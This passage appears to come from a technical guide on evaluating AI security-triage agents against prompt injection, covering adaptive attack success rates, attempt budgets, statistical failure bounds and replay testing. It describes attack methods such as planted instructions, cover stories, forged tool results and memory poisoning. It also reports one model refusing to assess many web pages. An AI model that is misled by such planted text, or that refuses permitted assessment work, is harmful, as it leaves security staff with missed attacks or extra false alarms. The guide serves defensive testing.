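| Erased cases | Detected attacks with no alert left in the queue | One that never closes an alert |
| Wrongful containment | Actions against harmless targets, per day and as a share of all actions | One that never acts |
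| Time to containment | Share of all attacks contained before they do damage, plus the median time | One that isolates everything |
| Service lost | People cut off by containment, multiplied by minutes | One that never acts |

The median containment time is misleading by itself because it leaves out attacks that were never contained. In Canale's simulation, this omission made automatic containment look better than it was.

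The SOC also needs a rule for runs that produce no answer. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), 229 of 3,240 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 ended without a usable plan. The researchers calculated some results three ways, leaving these runs out, counting them as successful attacks and counting them as failed ones. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to detect instructions planted in web pages, and Claude Fable 5.1 refused to assess at least a quarter of the pages. Its false-alarm rate on harmless HTML pages was 6.5% with refusals left out and 23.6% with every refusal counted as a flag. A SOC should count a refusal according to what its own software would do next, as extra work if the alert goes to an analyst and as a missed attack if the alert lapses.

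### Ordinary attacks and harmless activity

The SOC should first test the agent on inputs that contain no planted text. Otherwise it can't tell whether an attacker's text caused a mistake or the agent would have made it anyway.

Tests need to include harmless activity, which the PocketAgents trials lacked, and it needs to be chosen as carefully as the attacks. Tsegai and colleagues included 1,022 harmless alerts, but just three detection rules produced 981 of them, and 433 were successful mail sign-ins. A low false-alarm rate on such a set is weak evidence of how the defence will treat rarer legitimate work that attackers' cover stories imitate, such as a mail migration or an authorised penetration test.

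Matched pairs make the test more informative. Chen and colleagues built 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain a planted instruction, so a detector can't score well just by recognising suspicious topics. A SOC could do the same with the mailbox rule, showing the agent the alert once with a matching change record and once without. An agent that closes both alerts is probably trusting the rule's name, and one that escalates both isn't using the record.

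These tests should have the agent do its real job. In the *BrowseSafe++* experiments, in 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction during a task, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in a separate detection test. Asking an agent whether a log entry looks manipulated therefore doesn't show whether the entry would mislead it during triage.

Thresholds should stay fixed once scoring begins. Canale set them on three simulated worlds and then scored seven others. False alarms averaged 8.7 to 11.0 a day, close to the intended limit of ten, but each of the better signal-combining pipelines exceeded the limit in two to four of the seven worlds. A SOC whose analysts can handle at most ten false alarms a day should therefore set its thresholds to produce fewer.

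### Why fixed attack text is a weak test

Most early tests of defences against prompt injection used a fixed list of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers used automated attackers and more than 500 human participants, who could revise their attacks in response to a defence. The success rate rose above 90% against most of the 12.

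The gap arises because a fixed test measures whether one particular text works, while an attacker can keep trying different texts until one does. Even a low chance of success per attempt adds up, and an adaptive attacker also learns from each failure. Fixed texts also become less useful as tests over time, because developers can train their models to resist them.

Newer models have the same weakness. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The starting instructions came mostly from real websites. If an instruction failed, other models revised it using the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts in all. The table shows five of the agents.

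| Agent's model | Original text succeeded | Succeeded within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |

The fixed test also ranked the models incorrectly. Sonnet 5 followed the original texts about four times as often as GPT-5.5, yet the adaptive attacker succeeded against it less than half as often. A SOC that chose between them on the first column would have picked GPT-5.5, the weaker model against adaptive attacks.

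Attacks also worked far more often when they only had to change the agent's answer than when they had to make the agent change something, such as a file (41% versus 8% for Sonnet 5, and 81% versus 29% for GPT-5.5). This is a problem for triage, where a wrong answer is enough to close an alert.

Fixed attacks are still worth running because they are easy to run and repeatable, and an agent that fails them isn't ready for anything harder. They should include cover stories and forged tool results as well as direct instructions. They should also be run against the live model, since Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst was a poor predictor of the real one's mistakes.

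### How many attempts, and by whom

An adaptive test needs a stated number of attack attempts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports Success@N, the share of cases in which at least one of N separate attempts works, alongside the agent's success on ordinary tasks.

The SOC has to run all N attempts, because the success rate for a single attempt doesn't reliably predict the rate for many. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Evidently, some cases resist many attempts while others fail after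 a few. Attempts were closer to independent in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), which tested a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model's estimated chance of obeying a planted instruction at least once in ten attempts was 99.6%, or 93.6% if the attacker resent the same prompt each time.

The attacker's ability matters as much as the number of attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues set 16 attacking agents to work in teams that shared notes. For each of 100 invented tasks, such as booking a tutoring session, the agents had 320 attempts to make the defending model call a harmless tool unrelated to the task. The table gives the share of tasks in which the defending model resisted every attempt.

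| Defending model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon would have looked invulnerable to a tester who used only the weaker attacker. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the separate protections that normally surround Google's models, so a complete product might do better. But they tested attacks that give the model instructions, and it might do worse against a cover story, which contains no instruction to resist.

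Attackers can also carry lessons from one target to the next. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon in 35% of tasks when Argon started with no stored strategies and could not save any. When Argon could save each successful strategy for later tasks, resistance fell to 5%. A criminal group gains a similar advantage by attacking many customers of the same product. A SOC will miss this effect if it resets the attacker before each scenario it tests.

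The threat description should determine N. An attacker who retries every ten seconds could make 1,080 attempts in three hours, although an alert SOC might intervene after the fifth. An attacker with a private copy of the product can keep trying without interruption. It makes sense to run one test against the live SOC that ends when analysts step in, and another with hundreds of attempts against a copy. The attacker should receive only the feedback a real one could get. When a Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker could read Argon's reasoning, Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92%, so a SOC should keep its agent's reasoning private.

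Defences outside the model need the same testing. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine set-ups for protecting secrets, with another model revising the attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each response before releasing it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for policy checks, but it may not extend to verdicts, because code can search a response for a known password but has no comparable list of wrong verdicts.

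Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules. Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. The second figure is lower probably because the adapted attack was weak. It used one handwritten template against Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and the researchers left stronger attacks for later work.

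### What a test without failures shows

Canale's full pipeline erased none of the 25 attacks left to Gemini 4, and none of the seven that an adaptive attacker targeted. With so few attacks tested, the true failure rate could be much higher than these results suggest.

If an agent fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

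p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | True failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

For larger tests, 3/n is a good approximation. The caution was justified in the fresh worlds, where Gemini 4 erased four of the 23 attacks it decided (17%, with an upper bound of about 36%).

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no failures, or 473 with one. The SOC should choose the number of trials beforehand. If it stops as soon as the results look good, or restarts after each failure, the bound no longer holds.

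Each trial also has to use a different attack. Running one scenario 299 times can show that the agent handles that scenario reliably, but it provides almost no evidence about other scenarios. For this reason, *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark for biological data analysis, calculates its confidence intervals across tasks instead of individual runs.

Most tests fall somewhere between identical and independent runs. If a SOC runs each of k attacks m times, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same attack, the test is worth roughly this many independent trials:

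km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to 300 runs without a failure.

| Design | Correlation | Independent trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 attacks, once each | n/a | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30 attacks, ten times each | 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 30 attacks, ten times each | 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The correction can be large. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, cites research in which accounting for repeated runs more than tripled the standard errors. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent trials. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) shows how a statistical model can separate the sources of variation and estimate the difficulty of each test item.

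An estimated failure rate applies only to the attackers the SOC tested against. Argon resisted the weaker attacker in all 100 tasks, which would put its failure rate against that attacker below 3% if the tasks were independent. It failed in 13 tasks against the stronger attacker, which had the same number of attempts.

Cost shouldn't prevent a large test. At AIDA's price of 11 cents per alert, testing 299 attacks with 64 attempts each would cost about $2,100, plus the cost of the attacker's model. Writing 299 attacks that really differ from one another is probably the harder part.

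### Attack types kept out of tuning

A held-out test should use whole types of attack that the team left out when tuning its rules. If the team tunes the rules on one stolen-mailbox attack and tests them on another, the score mostly reflects what the rules already cover.

Canale's final pipeline found far fewer attacks of held-out types than of the types used for tuning. The problem isn't specific to language models. In a separate comparison without one, the share of attacks found fell from 85% to 22% with ordinary correlation rules, and from 97% to 30% with the software that linked related accounts and machines. A single average across familiar and unfamiliar attacks would hide this drop, so the SOC should report the results for each group separately.

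Someone outside the team should write the held-out attacks and keep them private until the design is final. Once the team has used a failure to improve the defence, that type of attack belongs with the tuning data, and the next version needs new held-out attacks. The team should also hold out some kinds of harmless activity, such as a large software rollout, because unfamiliar legitimate work can cause many false alarms.

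### Replaying attacks on a copy of the network

The tests so far examine the agent's decisions. To find out whether those decisions stop an attack, the SOC has to let the attack continue and see how far it gets, which is too dangerous on the real network.

*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) tests defences on emulated networks, which are software copies that run the real operating software of firewalls, switches and routers. A scripted attack runs once to set a baseline. One agent then proposes a change to the network, another turns it into device commands and a third reviews them. The system replays the same attack and counts the steps that still succeed. It also checks that the compromised machine can reach another internal machine and a website. A change counts as successful if fewer attack steps succeed than in the baseline and both checks pass.

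The June 2026 experiments covered four attacks, including ransomware and data theft, on three Linux-based networks. The agents all used GPT-5.4 mini and proposed 1,782 changes.

| Set-up | Changes that worked | Cost per change | Time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 10.7% | $0.09 | 60 seconds |
| Separate agents, no revision after review | 38.6% | $0.22 | 96 seconds |
| Separate agents, with revision | 46.7% | $0.47 | 124 seconds |

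Replay caught mistakes that a review of the commands would probably have missed. In the full system, 63.3% of attempts to harden individual machines worked, but only 5.8% of attempts to filter traffic at the network's edge did. Many of the failed filters looked correct but sat at the wrong point in the network or came after a rule that had already allowed the traffic.

A change counts as having "worked" if it blocks even one attack step, which is a modest standard. Even after the full system had combined its successful changes, the share of attack steps that succeeded fell by only about 52 percentage points. Its 583 proposed changes also came from 12 combinations of attack and network, so they are much weaker evidence about other attacks than one might expect from their number.

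The main limitation is that the attacker is scripted. If a change disables one program for copying files, the replayed attack fails at that step, but a real attacker could use another program. The agents also saw a record of the same attack that the system later used to judge them. Frydman and colleagues make no claim about adaptive attackers, Windows machines or other models. Their two connection checks would not detect that a change had stopped payroll, so a SOC should add checks of the services its staff use. It should also isolate the copy carefully, because one run exposed a known weakness that could let a program escape its container.

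A SOC can test its own defence by letting its agents respond during the replay, first to the scripted attack and then to an adaptive one. This gives all four measures at once, including any delay in approval or enforcement.

The same copy can be used for a recovery drill. A tester plants a false note about a mail migration in the agents' shared memory, lets them act on it, and then cuts off access to the model provider. The SOC records how long staff take to notice, whether the fallback rules keep alerts visible, and how many wrongly closed alerts the team recovers. The tester then replays the original attack to check whether the repair worked. This check is important because the agents in *SecRespond* were better at finding problems than at planning complete repairs.

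### Accepting the defence and retesting it

Before giving the agent authority, the SOC should be able to confirm each of these points:

- The test attacker had the access, feedback and number of attempts in the threat description.
- Erased cases, wrongful containment, time to containment and service lost all met limits set beforehand.
- The harmless activity included rare legitimate work that resembles an attack.
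- The results state how many different attacks the SOC tested, with an upper bound on the failure rate.
- Held-out attack types have their own results.
- Staff have run the SOC without the agent and restored it from a poisoned memory.
- A named person has accepted the remaining risk.

Passing applies only to the system the SOC tested. Some changes call for a full retest, others for part of one.

| Change | What to repeat |
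|---|---|
| New model or model version | Everything |
| New prompt, memory method or threshold | Normal performance, fixed attacks and adaptive attacks |
| New tool or permission | Adaptive attacks aimed at it, wrongful containment and the recovery drill |
| New data source or log format | The check for attacker-controlled fields, normal performance and adaptive attacks |
| A much stronger attacking model | Adaptive attacks |

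In the *BrowseSafe++* experiments, detection of some kinds of attack fell by 14 to 16 percentage points when the models read pages as Markdown, a simple text format.

A small nightly test can catch sudden changes between full tests. Canale generated a fresh simulated world and checked that each main measure stayed within three standard deviations of its reference value. Gradual decline is harder to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that it takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent to reliably detect a two-point difference between agents, and 36 to detect a one-point difference. A SOC that compares a new model with the old one on a single run could easily mistake a small decline for chance.
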